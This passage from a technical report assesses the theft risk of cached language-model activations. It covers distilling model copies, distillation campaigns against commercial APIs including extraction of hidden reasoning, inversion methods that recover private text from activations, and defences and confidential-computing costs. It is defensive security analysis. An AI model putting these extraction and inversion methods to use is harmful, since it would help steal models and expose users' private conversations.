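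2. Feed each version the activations that entered the original layer, and train it to produce the activations that came out.
3. Search for the combination of versions that meets a speed and memory target with the least damage.
4. Join the chosen pieces together and train the whole model to match the original's hidden states and output probabilities.

The loss in step 2 is the squared error divided by the error that an output of all zeros would have:

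$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{MSE}(\mathbf{o}_p, \mathbf{o}_c)}{\text{MSE}(\mathbf{o}_p, \mathbf{0})}$$

Here $\mathbf{o}_p$ is the original layer's output and $\mathbf{o}_c$ is the replacement's. A loss of 0 is a perfect match, and a loss of 1 is no better than replacing the output with zeros.

Step 2 used only 1 billion tokens, compared with more than 15 trillion for the original model. The assembled model scored 78.39 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, before it was trained as a whole, compared with 81.66 per cent for the original. Step 4 used 45 billion tokens and raised the assembled model's score to 80.20 per cent.

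When Bercovich and colleagues cut step 2 from a billion tokens to 250 million, the model scored 78.27 per cent on MMLU, compared with 78.54 for a similar model trained on the full amount. They also tried using only books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly literary works. That model kept about 92 per cent of the other model's score on science and mathematics questions, although novels contain little of either.

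This could worry a developer who has cached activations from every layer, because step 2 needs only matching inputs and outputs. But the new model did not have to learn most of its abilities from activations, because the search left the middle of the network (about layers 16 to 42) at full computational capacity, and many of the smaller pieces began as trimmed copies of the original weights.

A control experiment suggests that these inherited weights matter a great deal. Bercovich and colleagues trained a model with Llama 3.1 70B's architecture from random weights on 10 billion tokens. It scored 23.42 per cent on MMLU, about the same as guessing on four-option questions, while Nemotron-51B scored 79.7 per cent after the same number of tokens. However, the random model does not seem to have had the layer-by-layer training, so its score may understate what a thief with every layer's inputs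 and outputs could do.

Such a thief would need an enormous cache. At 16 bits per number, the activations from all 80 layers take up 1.3 megabytes per token, so a billion tokens would take up 1.3 petabytes, more than 9,000 times the size of the model's weights. The smaller run of 250 million tokens would still need about 330 terabytes.

### The gain over output probabilities

For step 4, Bercovich and colleagues compared losses on Nemotron-51B, using about 5 billion tokens for each run. Their hidden-state loss covered every layer and compared only the directions of the activations. MT-Bench tests conversation and is scored out of 10. The combined score is the average of the MMLU score and ten times the MT-Bench score.

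| What the student matched | MMLU | MT-Bench | Combined score | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before step 4) | 78.39 | 8.67 | 82.55 | 0.19 |
| Output probabilities | 79.33 | 8.68 | 83.07 | 0.10 |
| Hidden states | 79.40 | 8.74 | 83.40 | 0.16 |
| Both | 79.61 | 8.87 | 84.16 | 0.11 |
| Original model, for comparison | 81.66 | 8.93 | 85.48 | 0 |

The copy scored slightly higher on the two tests when trained on hidden states alone than on output probabilities alone, and highest when trained on both. The original model started 2.93 points ahead of the copy. Training on output probabilities closed 0.52 points of that gap, training on hidden states closed 0.85, and training on both closed 1.61.

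These differences may be partly noise. Almost 90 per cent of the gain from adding hidden states to output probabilities comes from MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions. Adding a third loss, ordinary text prediction, raised the combined score by 0.81 points when the model was trained on output probabilities alone, but lowered it by 1.13 points when hidden states were also used. There is no obvious reason for the effect to reverse.

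The last column of the table shows how closely each student matched the original model's predictions. The student trained on output probabilities alone came closest, and adding hidden states made the match very slightly worse.

*Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), from NVIDIA's earlier Minitron project, describes cutting a 15-billion-parameter model down to 8 billion and 4 billion parameters, then retraining the smaller models with the original as teacher. It recommends training the student on the teacher's output probabilities alone, unless the student has far fewer layers than the teacher. In that case, it recommends also using the teacher's intermediate states and embeddings.

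Later projects have mostly trained on output probabilities. *Minitron-SSM* (2025) uses only these to retrain a compressed hybrid model. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which compresses a Polish model, leaves out intermediate states because of the original Minitron results. Both projects chose their method based on earlier findings, so they are better evidence of what practitioners believe than of how well training on hidden states works.

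These experiments do not show how much hidden states would help a thief. The teacher's hidden states add little when a student keeps most of the teacher's layers, because its internal organisation is already close to the teacher's. They seem to help students that lose many layers and so have more to relearn. A thief's student would have none of the teacher's weights, so it might gain more than any student in these comparisons.

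The experiments also compare hidden states with complete output probabilities, which customers of commercial models rarely get. Hidden states may add little to these probabilities and still be far more useful than plain text for training a copy.

### Students with a different design

Hidden states can help transfer abilities to a model with a different architecture. In *Transformers to SSMs*, Bick, Li and colleagues (2024) used a method called MOHAWK to turn Phi-1.5, a Microsoft transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, into a state-space model, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of looking back at every earlier token. Training Phi-Mamba, the new model, took about 3 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of what developers typically use to train such a model from scratch. Phi-Mamba performed substantially better than earlier open non-transformer models.

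*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) sets out the three stages of MOHAWK:

1. Each layer of the student learns to mix information between tokens in the same proportions as the teacher's attention does.
2. Each layer learns to match the teacher's output, with the teacher's own activations as input.
3. The student takes over the teacher's remaining weights, including the MLPs and embeddings, and trains as a whole on the teacher's output probabilities.

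A cache of every layer's activations, with the tokens in order, would be enough for MOHAWK's second stage. The first stage also requires the attention weights between every pair of tokens, which the caches for sparse autoencoders described so far don't include, and the third requires part of the model itself. MOHAWK shows that the thief's student wouldn't have to share the teacher's design, but it doesn't show that activations alone are enough to build the student.

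One of the most common uses of training on hidden states today is to produce draft models, which make large models faster. A draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the predictions in one pass. When the predictions are right, this is faster than having the large model produce the tokens one by one. The EAGLE family of draft models predicts more accurately by taking the large model's hidden states as input.

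Earlier versions also trained the draft model to predict those hidden states. *EAGLE-3* (2025) drops this requirement on the grounds that it limits what the draft model can learn and lets errors build up. It was significantly faster than HASS, which kept the requirement, though the two methods also use different hidden states. Training a student to match its teacher's activations can therefore make it worse at predicting the teacher's words, at least when the student is very small.

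A draft model is far from a copy of its teacher. The core of EAGLE-3 is a single transformer layer, and it can't work without the teacher, which supplies the hidden states and checks every token it drafts. *P-EAGLE* (2026) uses four layers and works with models as large as OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Training it took only eight GPUs and three public datasets of chat, mathematics and code.

The hidden-state caches used to train these small models can still be large. *TIDE* (2026) describes an offline method that runs the large model once and saves its hidden states to disk, because training usually passes over the data several times. In one timed run, this preparation took about 6 of the 15 hours. Saving three layers of a model with a width of 8,192 at 16 bits per number takes 49 kilobytes per token, or about 10 terabytes for 200 million tokens.

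*TIDE* itself avoids that cache. It collects hidden states while the large model answers users and keeps only a small buffer, which it discards after each training cycle.

Offline caches for draft models keep each text's tokens in order, so they may be more useful to a thief than a shuffled cache from one site. A developer that secures its interpretability team's caches but leaves draft-model caches on an ordinary cluster may be protecting the less valuable data.

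### Copying embedding models

The closest published case to stealing a model from vectors alone involves embedding models, which turn a piece of text into one vector. Search engines use these vectors to find texts with similar meanings. OpenAI and Cohere sell access to such models, so a customer can collect as many vectors as they are willing to pay for.

*Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes copying models from both companies. The researchers sent texts to the commercial services, collected the vectors, and trained student models to produce the same vectors from the same texts. The students started as BERT base and BERT large, which are freely available, and learned to imitate the commercial models accurately and at low cost. The researchers also trained one student on vectors from both companies.

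Unlike the NVIDIA students, these students had none of their teachers' weights, but the researchers knew which text produced each vector and could choose the texts. The vector was also the teacher's final output, so a student that reproduces it can do the same job, whereas an activation from the middle of a language model is an intermediate result that later layers still have to process.

A thief who had the tokens in order and their activations at a middle layer could perhaps treat the lower half of the language model as an embedding model and train a student to reproduce it. They would then have to train the upper half on ordinary text, without a teacher. This might work, since the later layers would receive useful representations from the start, but it would take much more work than copying an embedding model.

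### From these experiments to a stolen cache

The main difference between most of these students and a thief's is what they start with.

| Work | What the student starts with | What the student gets from the teacher | Could an ordinary one-site cache supply this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues | Much of the teacher's network | Inputs and outputs of every layer; output probabilities | No |
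| *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* | A trimmed version of the teacher | Output probabilities, sometimes with intermediate states | No |
| Bick and colleagues | The teacher's MLPs and embeddings, by the last stage | Attention patterns, layer outputs and output probabilities | No |
| *EAGLE-3* | A small new network that needs the teacher to run | Hidden states, even after training | No |
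| *Can't Hide Behind the API* | A public model | Final vectors for chosen texts | Partly, with middle-layer vectors, if the tokens are in order |

All the researchers in the table could also run the teacher on new text, either directly or through a paid service. If a student performed badly in some area, they could collect more examples from that area. A stolen cache is fixed, so the thief can learn only from the texts the developer chose.

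Losing the tokens is an even bigger problem. The hidden-state loss compares the teacher's and student's activations for the same token in the same context. Suppose a thief has a vector that the teacher produced for the word "bank", but doesn't know the word or the sentence. They can't run the student on the same text to get an activation to compare with it. They could still train a sparse autoencoder on the vectors, but would have to recover the text before using them for ordinary hidden-state distillation.

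The thief would have an advantage over the control experiment with random weights, because they could start with a strong open-weight model and use the cache to improve it, much as the researchers who copied embedding models started with BERT. Even if the cache could never produce a frontier model from scratch, it might close part of the gap between an open model and a secret one.

Researchers could test this with two open models instead of a secret one. They could record the stronger model's activations at a single site, then train the weaker model on the same tokens in separate runs, using the text alone, the text with the recorded activations, and the text with output probabilities. They could also repeat the test with the cache shuffled or the labels removed to measure how much protection each step gives. The experiment would cost far less than training a frontier model, and its result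 would help developers decide how strictly to guard a cache.

### Distillation through public interfaces

A thief may not need activations, because developers can already distil a commercial model by asking it questions and training on the answers. A stolen cache of activations adds to the risk only if it provides something this method can't.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) described further campaigns, attributed them to seven laboratories in China, and gave counts for five of the seven.

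| Developer | Exchanges in the February account | Exchanges in the September account | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given | – |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | – | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
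| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The September counts come to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. If an average exchange contained 1,000 tokens, Alibaba's share alone would be about 150 billion tokens, 50 times as many as in Goodfire's cache for Kimi K2 Thinking. Such a campaign can therefore cover far more text than a typical cache, and the thief can choose the questions.

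MiniMax's campaign shows how useful it can be to choose which model to query. Anthropic released a new model during the campaign and reports that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A cache stolen from the old model would have contained no data from the new one.

Other American developers have reported similar activity. Google reported one campaign that sent more than 100,000 prompts to Gemini, according to Android Authority's *Can you clone Gemini by asking it enough questions?* (2026). The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that OpenAI, in a memo to the US Congress, accused DeepSeek of using disguised methods to copy American models.

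All these figures come from companies that compete with the developers they accuse or suspect, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the student model learned. Anthropic says that most of Zhipu's exchanges went towards cleaning up data it had already collected. Anthropic also reports that distillation brought significant gains in its own tests with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but gives no figures. The accounts are good evidence that developers consider distillation worth considerable effort, but weaker evidence of how closely their copies match the original.

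Public interfaces are also becoming less useful to distillers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. If the reduction lasts, a stolen cache would become more attractive by comparison.

Distillers also can't send questions to a model that a developer keeps private. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not available to the general public. For models like these, a cache might be one of the few sources of training data a thief could get.

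### Caches recorded on reasoning traces

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers often hide this reasoning trace and show customers only a summary or the final answer. A hard mathematics problem might have a one-line answer and a trace of several thousand words, including failed attempts. A student model can learn much more about how to solve other problems from the trace than from the answer alone.

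The recent campaigns suggest distillers value these traces highly. Anthropic reports that Alibaba, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Zhipu all tried to extract Claude's reasoning. One laboratory tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and used the few that worked in a larger attack. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an effort, under way by early July, to extract reasoning from OpenAI's models. OpenAI says this text can help others reproduce a model's abilities.

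A cache of activations recorded on reasoning traces could give a thief the same material without any of that work. If the files include the tokens, the thief can take just the text. The text of 3 billion tokens takes up only about 6 gigabytes, and would hold 1.5 million traces if the average trace is 2,000 tokens long. By comparison, Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges passing through Zhipu's system for cleaning extracted reasoning over ten days.

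A cache recorded on web text is much less useful to a thief, who can download similar text for free and so gains only the activations. Open models already represent ordinary language well, so a student model would probably learn less from these activations than from ones recorded while a frontier model solves a difficult problem.

The law may also treat the two kinds of data differently. LawAI argues that ordinary answers are hard to protect as trade secrets because anyone with an account can get them, but it thinks complete private reasoning traces or token probabilities would be different. A labelled cache of hidden reasoning contains those traces, which ordinary customers are not supposed to see.

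Developers can't leave out the reasoning activations, because a dictionary trained only on web text may miss the latents that matter when a model plans or considers deceiving someone. But they could keep those activations in a separate, smaller cache with stricter controls. Removing the token labels would also help, but only if a thief can't work out the text from the activations.

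## Experiments: recovering the text behind cached activations

An attacker may be able to recover text from a cache even after its tokens are deleted, because each activation carries information about the words that produced it. Researchers call this inversion. How well it works depends largely on whether the attacker also has the model's weights, the ability to run the model on new text, or a set of texts with their matching activations.

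### One vector for a whole text

Early experiments inverted text embeddings, which represent a whole text as one vector. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced Vec2Text, a model trained to reconstruct a text from its embedding. Vec2Text embeds each guess, compares the result with the target embedding and revises the guess, for up to 50 rounds. An attacker doesn't need the embedding model's weights, but must be able to run the model to make these comparisons and to produce millions of training examples.

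Vec2Text recovered 92 per cent of 32-token passages exactly from embeddings made with GTR-base, a public embedding model. With an OpenAI embedding model, it recovered 61 per cent of texts of about 32 tokens but only 8 per cent of texts of about 81 tokens. In a test on clinical notes, it recovered 26 per cent of the notes exactly but 89 per cent of the full names in them, so even a partly wrong reconstruction can identify a patient.

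An activation cache gives an attacker much more to work with, since it can hold a vector for every token.

### Why different texts give different activations

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, no two texts within a decoder-only transformer's context limit produce the same activation at their last token. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Decoder-only transformers are the usual design for chatbots, and each activation in them depends only on the current token and the ones before it. The result holds even though several parts of a transformer discard information when considered on their own.

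The proof has four steps:

1. Take two different texts and treat the squared distance between their last activations as a function of the model's weights. Because the model is built from smooth functions, this distance is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area.
2. Find one set of weights that gives the two texts different activations. This rules out the first case.
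3. Developers start training from random weights, which have zero probability of falling exactly on a set with no volume.
4. A step of ordinary training can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it onto such a set, so training doesn't create any collisions (different texts with the same activation).

The theorem assumes that weights and activations have unlimited precision. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to every layer but notes that computers round numbers, so the guarantee may not strictly hold. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the result to output probabilities, with the same caveat.

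When activations are rounded to 16 bits per number, some texts longer than about 3,900 tokens must share the same Llama 3.1 8B activation. Each activation holds 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits, and a token from the model's vocabulary carries up to 17 bits. Almost all possible texts of that length are gibberish, though, and a cache with a vector for every token doesn't rely on one vector to identify the whole text.

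Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in real models. They compared the last activations of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. They then took the ten texts with the closest activations and added each token in the vocabulary in turn to each text. They compared more than 343 billion pairs in each of two small models and again found no collisions.

Even if each text produces distinct activations, they are of little use to an attacker who has no way to recover the text from them. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) therefore counts a model as invertible only if someone can find a practical way to invert it.

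### Recovering text with the weights

Nikolaou and colleagues provide such a method, called SIPIT. It requires the model's weights and one layer's activations for every token of a text, in order. The first activation depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens until one reproduces it. It keeps that token, then finds the second the same way, and so on. A 10-token text with Llama 3.1's vocabulary needs at most 1.3 million trials, compared with about $10^{51}$ for trying every possible text.

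SIPIT uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to try first, and it tried less than 0.22 per cent of the vocabulary on average. It recovered all 100 test texts from GPT-2 small exactly, taking about 28 seconds for each 20-token text. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. SIPIT also recovered every 10-token text from versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with weights compressed to 4 bits.

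In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tested a slower method on GPT-2 small. The method recovered between 35 and 97.5 per cent of 10-token web texts exactly, depending on how many steps and candidate tokens it could use. Attackers can check the recovered text by running it through the model, because the error is about ten orders of magnitude smaller if every token is right. Most mistakes involved common words and punctuation, such as "the" and commas. Names, technical terms and digits were easier to recover, and random passwords may be too.

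Depth makes little difference to SIPIT, but methods that reconstruct the whole text at once work much less well on deeper layers. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, used such methods on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and recovered 53 per cent of short texts exactly from layer 2, 32 per cent from layer 16 and 4 per cent from layer 32. SIPIT's results suggest that the deeper activations still contain the text but that these methods have more trouble extracting it.

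The same approach worked on much longer texts. Dong and colleagues measured partial success with the F1 score, which is 100 when the recovered tokens match the original ones and falls when tokens are missing or wrong. They recovered a 4,112-token medical question with a score of 87 from activations in the middle of Llama 3 8B. Using activations from the middle of Qwen2.5-Coder, they exactly recovered 64 per cent of the longest prompts in one programming dataset and 50 per cent in another.

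Recovering a whole cache would take a lot of compute. SIPIT took about 550 seconds for each 10-token text from Llama 3.1 8B. At that speed, one GPU would need more than 5,000 years to recover the 3 billion tokens in a cache the size of Goodfire's. An attacker would more likely recover only particular texts, or speed up the search by trying likely words first.

### Recovering text without the weights

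An attacker who has some texts and their activations can train a separate model to translate activations back into text. Dong and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 8B using T5-base, a small public language model. The trained T5 model exactly recovered 61 per cent of texts averaging 26 tokens, 13 per cent of those averaging 89 tokens, and none of those averaging 177 tokens.

The results depend heavily on the training examples. A version trained on about 9,500 general texts worked well on mental-health questions but produced nothing meaningful for programming prompts. A larger target model gave no clear protection. With Llama 3.3 70B, the best F1 score was 91 for the mental-health questions and 60 for the programming prompts.

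More access to the target model can improve reconstruction. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) gives sample reconstructions for different numbers of queries. With the larger number, the attack recovered a passage about a music video nearly word for word, with errors such as "directs" for "directed".

Recovering text is hardest for a thief who has only the vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one without any matching pairs. They could then classify the documents and infer some of their attributes. However, developers train embedding models to capture a text's overall meaning, so the method may not work on activations from the middle of a language model.

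| Work | Vectors available | What else the attacker needs | Text length in tokens | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, GTR-base | One per text | To run the model; training pairs | 32 | 92% |
| Morris and colleagues, OpenAI model | One per text | To run the model; training pairs | About 81 | 8% |
| *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, GPT-2 small | One per token, in order | Weights | 20 | 100% |
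| Słowikowski and Majewski, GPT-2 small | One per token, in order | Weights | 10 | 35–97.5% |
| Dong and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | One per token, in order | Weights | Up to 63 | 4–53%, depending on the layer |
| Dong and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | One per token, in order | Training pairs | 26 on average | 61% |
| Jha and colleagues | One per text | Nothing from the target model | – | Not the aim; partial information only |

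An insider is far more dangerous than someone who has stolen only the cache. The slow version of SIPIT, which tries tokens in random order, requires only running the model on chosen text and reading the activations. An interpretability researcher may be able to do this even where security controls prevent anyone from reading the weights. An outsider can't read the activations through a commercial service that returns only text.

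An outsider who lacks training pairs could get them from a partly labelled cache. If they steal a labelled set for interpreting latents along with a larger unlabelled set, they can train on the first and apply the result to the second. Anthropic used a labelled set of 100 million tokens. At a thousand tokens per text, that would provide about 100,000 training examples, about ten times as many as in the 9,500-text experiment. Storing the two sets separately would make this attack harder.

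### Undoing the shuffle

Most of these attacks on language models use all of a text's activations in order, and a thorough shuffle destroys that order. An attacker with the weights may be able to restore it. They could run the model on every possible first token and search the cache for matching activations. For each match, they could try likely second tokens, search again, and continue until they had rebuilt the text. None of the experiments above tested this, but like SIPIT, it relies on the next activation identifying the next token once the earlier tokens are known.

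Missing activations would make the search much harder. Bricken and colleagues kept activations for only 250 tokens from each passage, and an attacker would have to guess several tokens at once to fill each gap. A developer could also leave out the first activations of each text, which are especially useful to an attacker because they depend on so few tokens.

Someone without the weights can't run this search. They could try training a model to translate single activations into text, but most activations represent a token in the middle of a text. Nikolaou and colleagues had the weights and still left recovery from one activation to future work. Shuffling therefore protects the text fairly well from a thief who has only the cache, but perhaps poorly from one who has also stolen the weights. If that thief restored the labels, the cache could again be used for hidden-state distillation.

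A secret order also protects less when the attacker can submit text. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes an attack on a protected KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that a model doesn't have to process earlier tokens again. The attacker submits texts that repeat one token, which makes the rows identical, so any remaining differences reveal how the system disguises them. A thief with a copied activation cache can't do this, but an insider could add their own texts to the recording.

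### Private text in the cache

A cache recorded on user conversations is in effect another copy of those conversations. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that companies should have the same data-protection duties for stored activations as for stored prompts. They contrast this with a 2024 opinion by Hamburg's data protection commissioner that a model's weights are not personal data. That opinion concerns what a model retains from training, whereas activations come directly from the text the model is processing. The legal argument comes from computer scientists and is not a ruling, but the experiments support its technical premise that someone who can run the model can recover the text from its activations.

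Such duties would apply even if the activations revealed nothing useful about the weights. If a user asks a developer to delete a conversation, for instance, the developer may also have to delete its activations. This is straightforward if the cache records which conversation each activation came from. Removing these labels makes theft less damaging, but if the cache is also shuffled, the developer would have to search for the activations by running the model on the conversation, or delete the whole cache.

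Unreleased training data raises a similar problem. It may include licensed books or expert answers that the developer paid for, and contracts may restrict who can see them. Hidden reasoning traces are also sensitive, because someone distilling the model could train on the recovered text. A developer that sends activations to an outside laboratory should therefore check whether it has permission to share the text itself. For this reason, Dong and colleagues include outside safety auditors among the possible attackers.

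### Defences and their cost to the dictionary

Using public text is the simplest defence, because a thief gains little by recovering something they can download. However, it makes the dictionary less complete, and the dictionary may lack good latents for refusals and other behaviour from real conversations. Public chat datasets would fill part of the gap. For private conversations, the developer could replace names, account numbers and passwords before recording, which removes some of the most sensitive and most easily recovered details.

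Adding noise to activations hides the text only if the noise is large enough. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT still works if the noise moves each activation by less than half the smallest distance between the activations that any two candidate tokens would produce. Random noise can often be much larger than this and still fail to hide the text, because it spreads over thousands of directions and only the part along the line between two candidates affects the choice between them. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, noise 20 times as long as that half-distance would still let an attacker choose correctly between two candidates more than 99 per cent of the time, though choosing among a whole vocabulary would be harder.

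Experiments with noise had mixed results. Morris and colleagues found a noise level that reduced search quality by only 2 per cent but cut reconstruction quality to 13 per cent of its original value. Dong and colleagues had less success with language models. Adding noise to Llama 3 8B's input stopped their trained translation model only at levels that reduced Llama's MMLU score to chance. Adding noise directly to the activations stopped their weight-based method even at the lowest level tested, but the translation model still worked at levels that noticeably harmed Llama's answers.

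MMLU scores are a poor guide to how much noise would harm a dictionary. Training averages over billions of activations, so a dictionary might still learn the strongest directions even when the noise ruins the model's answers. But a dictionary can't predict random noise, so if the noise has a tenth as much variance as the activations, the dictionary can explain at most about 91 per cent of the total variance. Noise would probably do the most damage to weak or rare features, which may include the ones a safety team is looking for.

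Rounding activations to lower precision looks like a worse tradeoff. In tests of Llama 3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions at 8 bits and only a small number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Even Yeung's better 4-bit method changed many of the latents a dictionary learned. Rounding would therefore change the dictionary considerably while leaving most texts distinguishable. Dong and colleagues found that compressing the model's weights had almost no effect on inversion.

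Deleting the cache after training protects the text without changing the dictionary, if the developer also deletes backups and temporary copies from the shuffle. To train another dictionary, the developer would have to run the model again, which would cost about $1,000 in GPU time for a cache like Goodfire's, by the earlier estimate. The developer could keep a small labelled set for interpreting latents, ideally recorded on public text. Deletion doesn't prevent theft during training, so a cache of private text would still need strong protection for those days or weeks.

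## Performance measurements: running the training job on secured hardware

A developer that keeps its activation cache on secured machines also has to train its sparse autoencoders there, and the security measures can slow training. Of these measures, confidential computing, which shields data from whoever runs the machine, has the most published timings. No one appears to have timed sparse autoencoder training under confidential computing, so any estimate has to come from measurements of other jobs.

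### How confidential computing works on a GPU

NVIDIA has published only an outline of its system. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out many of the details by intercepting the messages between its parts. Setting up and using a protected GPU involves these steps:

1. The processor starts a confidential virtual machine, an isolated system whose memory it encrypts with a key that the host's administrators never have. Intel's version of this technology is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.
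2. The GPU starts up, accepting only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. It then agrees on a shared secret with the driver inside the virtual machine, and both sides derive encryption keys from it.
3. The hardware proves what it is running, a step called attestation. The processor signs a measurement of the software that it loaded, and the GPU signs a report with a key that traces back to one burned into the chip. A remote computer checks both before it sends anything secret, such as the key to an encrypted cache.
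4. To send data to the GPU, the processor encrypts it and puts it in a staging buffer outside the protected memory. The GPU fetches the data from there and decrypts it.
5. Inside the GPU, the data is unencrypted, and a hardware firewall stops the host from reading it.
6. If the job uses several GPUs, they exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. The Blackwell generation encrypts this traffic. With the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the operator instead assigns a whole group of connected GPUs to one user.

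None of this restrains people with accounts inside the virtual machine. A researcher who can run arbitrary code there can read the weights and the cache, so the developer still needs an egress limit. Gu and colleagues note that the design does not defend against attackers who open the chip and probe it, and they cite many flaws researchers have found in Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines.

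Attestation takes only about 0.2 seconds in the system that Sommer, Misono and colleagues built for AMD processors (*CVM-Store*, 2026). But if the measurement includes the research code, someone has to approve a new measurement whenever that code changes, which could take much longer.

### Measured slowdowns

Confidential mode barely slows arithmetic on the GPU. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found that a B300, one of the Blackwell GPUs, multiplied matrices at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed. Copying data from the processor to the GPU slowed much more, from 55 to 11 gigabytes a second. Programs normally start a copy and carry on with other work, but in confidential mode the part of the program that started the copy has to wait for it to finish. Copies that would normally run at the same time also have to queue.

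A large language model does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it receives, so slow copying hardly affects it. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) reports almost no slowdown for Llama 3.1 70B on an H100. The smaller Phi-3 14B took 18 per cent longer to produce its first token and 5 per cent longer for each later one.

Jobs that copy more data lose more throughput in confidential mode. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly swapped language models in and out of an H100's memory, so the models' weights crossed the encrypted path each time. Turning confidential mode off raised throughput by 45 to 70 per cent. This is probably the inference test most similar to training a sparse autoencoder.

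The largest slowdowns come from early work on training. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that training on four GPUs took 8.7 times as long on average with the hardware secured, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. Each GPU held a full copy of the model, and the GPUs combined their gradients after every batch. For GPT-2 XL, this took more than 140 exchanges, each encrypted separately. Using fewer, larger exchanges reduced the slowdown to a factor of 3.

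NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for this kind of training, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption code and ran it on the GPUs' general-purpose cores. Blackwell's built-in encryption is much faster. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained two models on eight B200 GPUs. Training took 11 to 13 per cent longer with confidential mode on, or 24 per cent longer in a run that used 8-bit numbers. They also split the models across the GPUs differently from Lee and colleagues, so the hardware may not explain all of the improvement.

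| Hardware | Job | Effect of confidential mode | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Running Llama 3.1 70B | Close to zero | *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* |
| H100 | Running models while swapping them in and out | 31–41% lower throughput | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |
| Four GPUs, emulated encryption | Training six models | 8.7 times as long on average | Lee and colleagues |
| One B200 | Running Qwen3-8B with unmodified software | 34–39% lower throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
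| Four or eight B200s | Running MiniMax-M2.7 with tuned software | 1.5–3% lower throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | Training models with 41 and 43 billion parameters | 11–24% longer | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B300 | Running various models | 1–28% lower throughput | Yin and Wang |

Software explains much of the range on Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid reduced the loss on a single GPU to under 1 per cent with patches that let the main program continue while another thread waits for the copy. Both Blackwell studies come from companies that sell confidential computing. Many of Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs, so small differences between those figures mean little.

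### An estimate for sparse autoencoders

Training a sparse autoencoder takes far less arithmetic per byte of input than running a language model. For each token, Gemma 2 9B receives about 4 bytes of text and performs about 18 billion FLOP, while an autoencoder trainer with 131,000 latents receives 14 kilobytes of activations and performs 5.6 billion FLOP. Gemma therefore does more than 10,000 times as much arithmetic per byte, so measurements on language models could greatly underestimate the slowdown for this job.

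The trainer that Lieberum and colleagues used for a dictionary of this size took in a batch of 4,096 activations (59 megabytes) every 45 milliseconds, or 1.3 gigabytes a second. That is 12 per cent of what Yin and Wang's encrypted path could carry. Copying a batch over that path would take 5.2 milliseconds instead of 1.1. The slower copying doesn't lengthen training if a separate thread fetches the next batch during the arithmetic, but training takes about 12 per cent longer if the program waits for each copy.

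Faster chips make the problem worse because they speed up the arithmetic but not the encrypted path. At the speed Yin and Wang measured, one B300 does this arithmetic about three times as fast as the eight TPUv3 chips that Lieberum and colleagues used. Sparse kernels could reduce the arithmetic by a further factor of up to six.

| Setup | Arithmetic per batch | Confidential copy per batch | Training time if they overlap | Training time if they don't |
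|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as the eight TPUv3 chips | 45 ms | 5.2 ms | Unchanged | 12% longer |
| One B300 | 15 ms | 5.2 ms | Unchanged | 35% longer |
| One B300 with ideal sparse kernels | 2.5 ms | 5.2 ms | 2.1 times as long | 3.1 times as long |

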